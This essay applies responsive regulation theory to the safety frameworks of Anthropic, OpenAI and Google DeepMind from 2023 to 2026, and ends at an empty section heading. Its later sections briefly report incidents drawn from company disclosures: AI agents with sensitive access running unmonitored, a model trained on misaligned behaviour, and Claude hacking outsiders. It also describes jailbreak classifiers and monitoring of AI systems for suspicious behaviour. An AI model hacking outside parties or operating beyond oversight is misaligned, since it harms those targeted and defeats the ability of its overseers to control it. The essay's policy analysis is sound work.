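# Voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks as industry self-regulation: a reading through responsive regulation theory

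## What responsive regulation theory says about firms that write their own rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written and published a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from the company's own frontier models. In May 2024, a wider group of companies promised in Seoul to do the same. In its pure form, self-regulation means that firms write, monitor and enforce their own rules without the backing of a public authority.

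Scholars of regulation have long argued about when to trust rules that firms write for themselves. One influential answer is responsive regulation, the theory that regulators should begin with persuasion and then escalate or ease off according to how a firm behaves. Its founding texts date from the 1980s and early 1990s and use coal mines, drug factories and nursing homes as examples.

### Enforced self-regulation

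In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) argued that governments cannot afford enough inspectors, and that the ones they have know less than the people they inspect. He found that at one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, head office sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. Companies may therefore be better able than the state to police themselves, but they may not be willing to. Braithwaite expected purely voluntary programmes to fade once compliance cost companies significant money.

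His proposal was to keep the firm's knowledge and put the law behind it. The government would compel each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. An agency would approve the draft or send it back as too weak, holding it to minimum standards that the legislature had set, and citizens' groups could comment before the agency decided. The company would then pay for an internal compliance group to monitor its operations. Government inspectors would spend most of their effort auditing that group, to see whether it was independent and whether anyone ever faced discipline. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency, and a director who kept quiet would commit a crime. Breaking the company's own approved rules would be an offence. (Meta-regulation is the broader term for public oversight of how well firms regulate themselves, as opposed to direct inspection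 of what they do.)

Braithwaite found that people had already been prosecuted under privately written rules. American coal mines could submit their own roof-support plans for official approval. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a mine official was sentenced to sixty days in jail for not following the approved plan. Approval usually placed little burden on the agency, taking a couple of person-days for most mine plans, though an innovative one could take thirty. However, Braithwaite could not find a working example of the whole scheme, combining private rules, public enforcement and a monitored compliance group.

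He acknowledged the weak points. Agencies would have to read a great many rulebooks, and his view that the savings would outweigh the cost was, he said, a guess. Business might also find it easier to weaken rules settled one firm at a time, since a national campaigner who would fight a lax national pollution standard may never hear about one factory's permit. Company lawyers would read a draft more closely than any civil servant and slip in provisions whose effect the agency missed. He wrote that there was "no satisfactory answer" to this last problem, except that business finds loopholes in every system.

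The compliance group troubled Braithwaite's early readers most, because nobody can fully guarantee its independence. Even if managers lose control over its budget and promotions, they can still refuse its travel requests or give it bad offices. Braithwaite replied that he had seen such groups in drug companies win fights against executives who wanted to put profit before safety. That is real evidence, but it comes from an industry with fairly settled tests, such as whether a batch of tablets is at full strength. His confidence carries over less easily to frontier AI, where experts still dispute what the tests should be.

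### The enforcement pyramid

Ten years later Braithwaite and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres made this scheme part of a larger one in *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992). They wanted to end an old dispute between people who thought that companies obey only under threat and people who thought that persuasion was enough. Braithwaite's fieldwork suggested that the same managers respond to threats at some times and to persuasion at others. A regulator who only persuades will fail with a firm that is thinking about money, while one who mostly punishes will insult people who meant to comply and teach the industry to resist. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles's estimate, from his work on American price controls in the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat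 to the 5 percent was credible.

Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid turns this into a procedure. In their example, the wide base is persuasion, which regulators use most. Above it come a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up a step when a firm resists and back down when it reforms. They drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base, enforced self-regulation above it, and then two levels of direct government command, the higher one with automatic punishment. On this view, an industry may write its own rules only as long as it makes them work.

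The sanction at the tip of the pyramid matters even if the regulator almost never uses it. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the harsher this sanction is, the more regulation can stay at the base. Losing a licence also stops a firm that neither conscience nor fines can move. But a severe sanction with nothing beneath it is close to useless. If an agency's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it will hardly ever do so, and the stations know it. Colin Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls this a "broken pyramid" and suggests that it may be worse than having no formal sanctions at all. He notes that some British public watchdogs without formal sanctions used press exposure as their strongest measure. This can work on bodies that fear bad publicity, but it depends on journalists taking an interest.

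A study of ninety-six Australian agencies gives the pyramid some support. It identified a cluster of agencies, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but spoke softly and rarely or never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others, so the claim that such powers cause good behaviour is still a hypothesis.

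### The enforcement game

Part of the argument is mathematical. Ayres and Braithwaite took it from the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both lose if both defect. In Scholz's pollution example, a firm that cleans up in good faith under a flexible regulator spends $2 million. If it evades a flexible regulator it spends $1 million. Evasion under strict enforcement costs it $3 million, and good-faith compliance met with strict enforcement anyway costs $4 million. Subtract each figure from five and the payoffs to the firm are these:

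| | Regulator is lenient | Regulator is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 1 |
| Firm evades | 4 | 2 |

In either column, the firm gets one point more by evading than by complying. If the two sides meet only once, a firm that cares only about money will evade. The regulator is similarly tempted to be harsh, so they end up in the bottom right corner, where the firm gets 2 instead of 3 and the regulator removes 75 tons of pollution instead of 100.

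Now suppose that they meet again and again, and that the regulator plays tit-for-tat: lenient in the first round, and after that lenient if the firm complied last time and harsh if it evaded. Let δ be the weight that the firm gives to the next round compared with the present one, from 0 (none) to 1 (equal). Evading today gains the firm 1 point today. It also brings harsh treatment in the next round, and harsh treatment costs 2 points whatever the firm does then, since 3 drops to 1 and 4 drops to 2. Compliance is therefore worth it only when

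2δ ≥ 1, that is, δ ≥ ½.

Summing the discounted values over all rounds gives the same answer. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) and evading forever is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), and these are equal at δ = ½.

If the regulator never punishes, the firm gets 4 for evading and 3 for complying in every round, so it does better by evading however much it values future rounds. The same is true if the regulator is always harsh, because the firm then gets 2 for evading and 1 for complying. The firm has a reason to comply only if the regulator's treatment of it depends on its conduct.

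If harsh treatment cost 4 points instead of 2, a δ of one quarter would be enough for the firm to comply, which is the argument for a tall pyramid. But poor monitoring can offset a severe penalty. The game assumes that the regulator notices every evasion. If it notices only half of them, the expected loss falls from 2 points to 1, and the firm complies only if it values the next round as highly as this one.

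### Capture, and a place for outsiders

The conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate also encourage capture, in which the regulator adopts the firm's point of view. The Australian study found gentler enforcement where an agency dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back, and hired many of them from that industry. This gentleness could reflect trust or capture. In the game, a captured regulator stays lenient after the firm evades the rules, so the firm keeps collecting its 4 points indefinitely.

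Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, in which a public interest group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same legal right to sue or prosecute. Their simplest example is workplace safety, where an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting, and can bring a case if the inspector will not. A firm that wants to cheat without being challenged must then win over the group as well as the agency, and rival groups are ready to replace any group that the firm wins over.

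They saw two difficulties. A zealous group may go after firms that are cooperating, which would remove their reason to cooperate. Legal rights are also of little use to a group that cannot afford its own technical experts, so the state may have to pay for them. The second difficulty looks especially serious for frontier AI, where few people have the relevant expertise and many of them work for the companies.

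### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two American industries show how effectively firms can police one another. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, damaged the chemical industry's reputation, its main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes for members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and lists the risks of any such scheme: the worst firms may join to hide their poor performance, members may reduce their efforts after joining, and firms that stay out may still benefit from the industry's better reputation. By the late 1990s the association had 197 members, which made about 90 percent of the country's basic chemicals.

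King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the programme to test whether membership would make good practice the norm or whether, without explicit sanctions, firms would join without doing the work. They compared members' toxic emissions with those of chemical firms outside the programme and found that members were not improving any faster. The comparison matters because the whole industry was getting cleaner, so anyone looking only at members would have seen progress and credited the codes. Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

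By then the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

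Nuclear power is a hopeful example of self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade one another's plants. Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged this self-regulation a surprising success. As the title suggests, the companies depended on one another. A serious accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them, so each had a stake in the safety of even the worst-run plant.

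Rees's book is a case study of one industry, with no comparison group like King and Lenox's. Other accounts divide the credit for safety differently. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements against new plants, and points to the added rules and tougher enforcement that followed the accident. INPO also always worked alongside a federal commission that licensed the reactors and could shut them down, so the industry's self-regulation sat low on the enforcement pyramid, with the threat of shutdown above it.

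Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few firms, and a disaster at one could hurt them all. But the comparison is limited because AI developers compete for the same customers, while the electric utilities of the 1980s mostly held local monopolies and lost nothing by helping a neighbour run its reactor well.

### Objections and replies

Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that persuasion fails when the game has no next round, as with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will never meet again. Since punishing every such offence would cost too much, they would save punishment for the most serious. AI developers do not look like one-off offenders, because they are few and release models repeatedly. But δ, the weight a firm gives to later penalties, also depends on what the firm believes about the future. A company convinced that the next model will decide the race may give later penalties well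 under half their full weight, even if it expects to deal with the regulator often.

Ayres and Braithwaite judged that regulators more often fail by never climbing the pyramid. They thought most agencies would overcome their reluctance to punish only when evasion was extraordinary. Tripartism can help because it lets someone other than the regulator bring the case. Moderate sanctions can also help, since an official who would never close a plant may still impose a fine. Lawyers, by contrast, worry that so much discretion lets two firms commit the same breach and receive different treatment. Scott answers that regulators should have to publish their enforcement policies and what they do under them, which would make the discretion visible but would not make the treatment equal.

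Under tit-for-tat, a regulator responds to a firm's first evasion only after it happens, which is too late if that evasion causes a catastrophe. Other parts of the theory address this problem. Braithwaite wanted some limits kept out of negotiation. He argued that the maximum level of coal dust should be the same everywhere and that a mine unable to meet it should close. He also held that where misconduct could do profound damage, voluntary self-regulation may supplement government control but can never be an alternative to it. Several of the Australian agencies that relied on persuasion also had the power to keep a drug or a car off the market until they were satisfied. A regulator can therefore try persuasion first when a firm lapses, while still enforcing fixed limits and blocking products it has not approved. For the worst risks of frontier AI, the case for company-written rules depends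 on those limits and blocking powers, not on tit-for-tat.

In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, Orly Lobel (2025) applies the pyramid to AI governance as a whole, arranging its tools from soft and collaborative to hard and adversarial. She argues that regulators should consider the full range and be ready to experiment, because the right mix depends on the context. For safety frameworks specifically, the older responsive regulation theory can be reduced to five questions about a company's rules: who writes them, who approves them, who checks that the company follows them, what happens after a breach, and what role outsiders have.

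## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote and rewrote their rules, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul promises. All three have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic had done so eight times by July 2026.

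### The if-then commitment

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it explained that it had built the original around if-then commitments. These are promises that if a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability, the company will have named safeguards in place before it goes further. Such a promise suits people who disagree about the danger. Someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever help to build a weapon can still sign it, because it would never require the safeguards if the doubt is right.

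Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. If a model's capabilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, the company was to pause training or hold back the release.

The promise first took effect in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. A model would cross the relevant threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's tests had ruled this out for earlier models but could not rule it out for Opus 4, so the company activated ASL-3 as a precaution, although it had not shown that the model could provide such help.

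ASL-3 covers deployment and security. The deployment measures limit what customers can get out of the model. Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen questions and answers and block those related to such weapons. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, the tricks that get around safeguards. The security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

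Anthropic later judged that it had done all this alone and at reasonable cost. This gives self-regulation only limited support, because Braithwaite's doubts were about rules that are expensive to follow.

Eight days before the switch, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) describes version 2.2 as a minor revision to a footnote. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people inside the company working for a capable government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer required protection against a skilled employee who set out to steal the weights. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, because trusted staff are very hard to stop. But Anthropic weakened the standard just before it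 had to meet it, and did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differed

OpenAI's first framework graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or lower in every area to be released, and high or lower to be developed further. Anthropic's thresholds triggered a list of protections, whereas OpenAI's limited the risk that remained after protections were applied. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decided, and the board could overrule it.

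Google DeepMind defined Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These were the points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company planned tests that would give warning before a model reached one of these levels. If the safeguards were not ready by then, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. Because it could take those steps instead of pausing, its stopping rule was the loosest of the three. The first version also left open who inside Google would decide.

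Both companies rewrote these rules in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 version kept only two levels. A model at the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and said it would handle it through other policies. The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met them.

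Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, had a similar escape clause. The company wrote that some safeguards do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Otherwise, its revisions mostly added duties. Version 2.0 recommended a security level for each threshold. It also required a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, for a corporate governance body to review before release. Version 3.0, of September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added earlier-warning levels.

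### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made the largest change to any of the three frameworks in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its policy withdrew that promise. One column of the policy's central table now lists what the company plans to do alone, and another lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

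The threshold for automated research illustrates the difference. Version 2.1 required safeguards once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that developers at a similar threshold would need security roughly at SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but this is a recommendation to industry. Anthropic itself plans "moonshot" research into better security.

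Version 3.0 also created new duties, mostly to disclose information. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers the dangers its models pose, the safeguards against them and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated targets, which it describes as goals rather than hard commitments, and publicly grade itself on meeting them. If it wants to proceed with a risky model partly because rivals' models would create the danger anyway, it must explain that reasoning. When that reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

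An appendix makes some of Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes that it holds a significant lead. It also aims to follow the industry recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. These clauses resemble tit-for-tat, except that each firm responds to other firms and no regulator tracks compliance. Anthropic also admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies.

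The Trust was set up to hold the company to its public mission and can choose members of its board. Version 3.2, of April 2026, let it demand an external review of a risk report and gave it approval over the reviewers. These powers matter because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones. But when the board changes the policy itself, it merely consults the Trust, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

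### Learning or retreat?

Anthropic's first argument for the rewrite is that risk proved hard to measure. It had expected thresholds to be clear lines that would persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models' test results were in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had the same trouble with research automation. Two weeks before version 3.0, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but wrote that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

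The other half of the defence is that if one careful developer stops and the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Some safeguards may also be out of reach for any single company. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that SL5, the highest level of security, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it argues that admitting the problem and promising only what it could deliver was more honest.

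The opposing argument is that a company makes an if-then commitment early because it expects that keeping it will be hard later, when it will have reasons not to. If the company can rewrite the commitment as the condition comes near, the commitment protects nobody in the situation it was written for. On this view, the timing counts against Anthropic, which withdrew its unilateral promise just as it was losing confidence that its models were below the threshold. Disclosure is a poor substitute, because a company can accurately report a danger and keep creating it.

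Uncertain tests justify replacing sharp thresholds with longer arguments about safety, but they do not by themselves explain why a company should stop promising to keep its own risks acceptable. Anthropic relies on the argument about competition to explain that change. It says it knew in 2023 that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would have stepped in by then, and the main thing it learned in the meantime was that they had not. The revision therefore looks like a retreat that Anthropic had partly foreseen and explained openly, but the explanation does not make the public any safer if competitive pressure is as strong as the company believes.

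Some revisions have gone in a different direction, though. The versions after 3.0 gave the Trust its powers over external review and clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) still described it as the latest version on November 6. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated research threshold.

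### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Version 3.4 gives Anthropic two grounds for determining that the threshold for automated research has been met. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic can plausibly attribute in substantial part to AI doing the research, with greater acceleration likely to follow.

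Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, which gives

3 × 3 = 9

as the yearly growth in effective scale. Two such years in one give 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the pace effective scale grows 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold. The comparison is with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The company need not wait until it has measured the doubling, because expecting it is enough.

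Anthropic used that last provision. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the change through the company's filings for its stock market listing. On November 2 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the November 10 filing concerns a trend. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

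The evaluation group METR had already questioned Anthropic's earlier judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated that figures in the private report implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, which in the policy's example would mean about 76-fold yearly growth instead of 81-fold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the private report, concluded that it had. When informed people disagree over a gap of a few percent, whoever makes the official determination has a good deal of freedom.

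Crossing the threshold triggers the company's own plan, not the stricter industry column. Under that plan, Anthropic is to pursue its security moonshots, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It must also get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounties combined.

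Some of this work was under way before November. Anthropic had launched the moonshots by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed its jailbreak-finding goal for chemical and biological weapons on October 6, almost three months early. The roadmap seems to have led the company to prepare. It also means meeting the threshold required less new action than the same step would have under the old ASL system.

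The policy also requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. Because the November determination rests on future models, this requirement may not apply until one of them exists. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

### What Anthropic paused

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the field had to slow down enough to steer safely. Reports often conflated the delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release, though it also quoted Amodei's separate account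 of the release pause. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | To block harmful use by customers |
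| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model further | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights and improve alignment |

The release pause is therefore about misuse, and it has no fixed end date. It covers new models, not those already on sale, and because it applies to "general" release, Anthropic could still release new models to selected customers. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed as a rule for significantly more powerful models.

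These decisions took substantial time and staff. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic did slow down on its own, at least briefly, although a month earlier Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as showing that it would not.

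Amodei presented the training delay as a proactive choice to meet a higher standard, not a response to an incident. Anthropic had added a sentence in version 3.1 clarifying that it could pause even when its policy did not require it to. It is equally free to end such a pause. The delay is good evidence of Anthropic's willingness to accept delay in late 2026, but little evidence of how the company would behave under different leaders or with a rival close to overtaking it.

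Anthropic's conduct up to then had not reassured critics. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. The statement was first published the day before the company's shares began trading. Amodei answers with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. The early history partly supports him, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But companies can just as easily copy escape clauses, and by February 2026 all three frameworks made some protections depend on what competitors did.

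### Who writes the rules and who approves them

Each of the three companies writes its own rules and can change them without a public authority's approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. Readers can then object, and two clarifications in version 3.1 came from their comments, but they don't see a revision until the board has approved it. Under enforced self-regulation, readers could have commented before the decision, and an agency could have rejected version 2.2 or 3.0.

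In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are adequate.

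## Outside assessments of whether companies kept their commitments, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

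The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, but it gave them no power to approve a framework or to punish a company that broke its commitments. Nonprofit groups, journalists and a few legislators have done the checking instead. They can ask what a framework contains, whether the company follows it, and whether the safeguards reduce the risk. Anyone can read a framework, but the companies hold most of the evidence about conduct and risk.

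### Who published a framework, and what the frameworks contain

Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published safety frameworks by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are also missing from METR's twelve.

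METR also recorded which elements each policy includes. Three of the elements it looked for correspond closely to the Seoul promises, and the table shows them alongside the overall scores Stelling and colleagues gave the same companies.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
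| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

On METR's reading, only six of the twenty signatories, the first six listed, had a policy with all three basic elements of what they had promised. This count is generous because METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a heavily qualified stopping rule counts as much as a firm one. Anthropic's row describes version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company withdrew its unilateral promise.

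Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks in more detail. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0 (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary). The median company scored 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues accept that the AI industry's youth explains part of the gap with older industries. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice already in any company's framework for each criterion.

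All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. All twelve also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

The exact rankings are less reliable. The criteria come from a scheme that one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, helped write, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six domains, also placed Google DeepMind higher. Those assessments count safety research and other documents, while Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the framework and marked down phrases such as "if deemed necessary."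 A company could therefore raise its score in their assessment by rewriting its framework, without making any model safer.

### Whether companies did what they said

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

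Companies had also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues' peer-reviewed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company could score zero either because its security was poor or because it had not disclosed its security measures.

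Anthropic itself reported its first lapses in October 2024. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and left out some standard elicitation methods, which draw out a model's full abilities. It also had not tested its safety buffer, the margin that should ensure tests detect a problem before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. The weak elicitation matters far more than the delay, because a test that underestimates a model can hide that it has crossed a threshold.

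In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had released the model in March but published its safety documentation only weeks later, with little detail about outside testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The Seoul text calls for transparency but sets no deadline for publishing test results, so neither side could use it to prove its case.

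The case against xAI is clearer. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month after the model's release, did not include them. METR still credits xAI with having thresholds because the final version describes quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize."

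Outsiders could catch these lapses because a missing document is easy to notice. Failures inside a company usually come out only if the company reports them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These classifiers were central to its ASL-3 protections. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other failures from the same disclosure. Anthropic had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and unrestricted, and had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

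Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, but they also show that its controls were weaker than its policy implied. Companies that publish less may have had just as many. A company's first account of an incident can also be wrong. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled this better.

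### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

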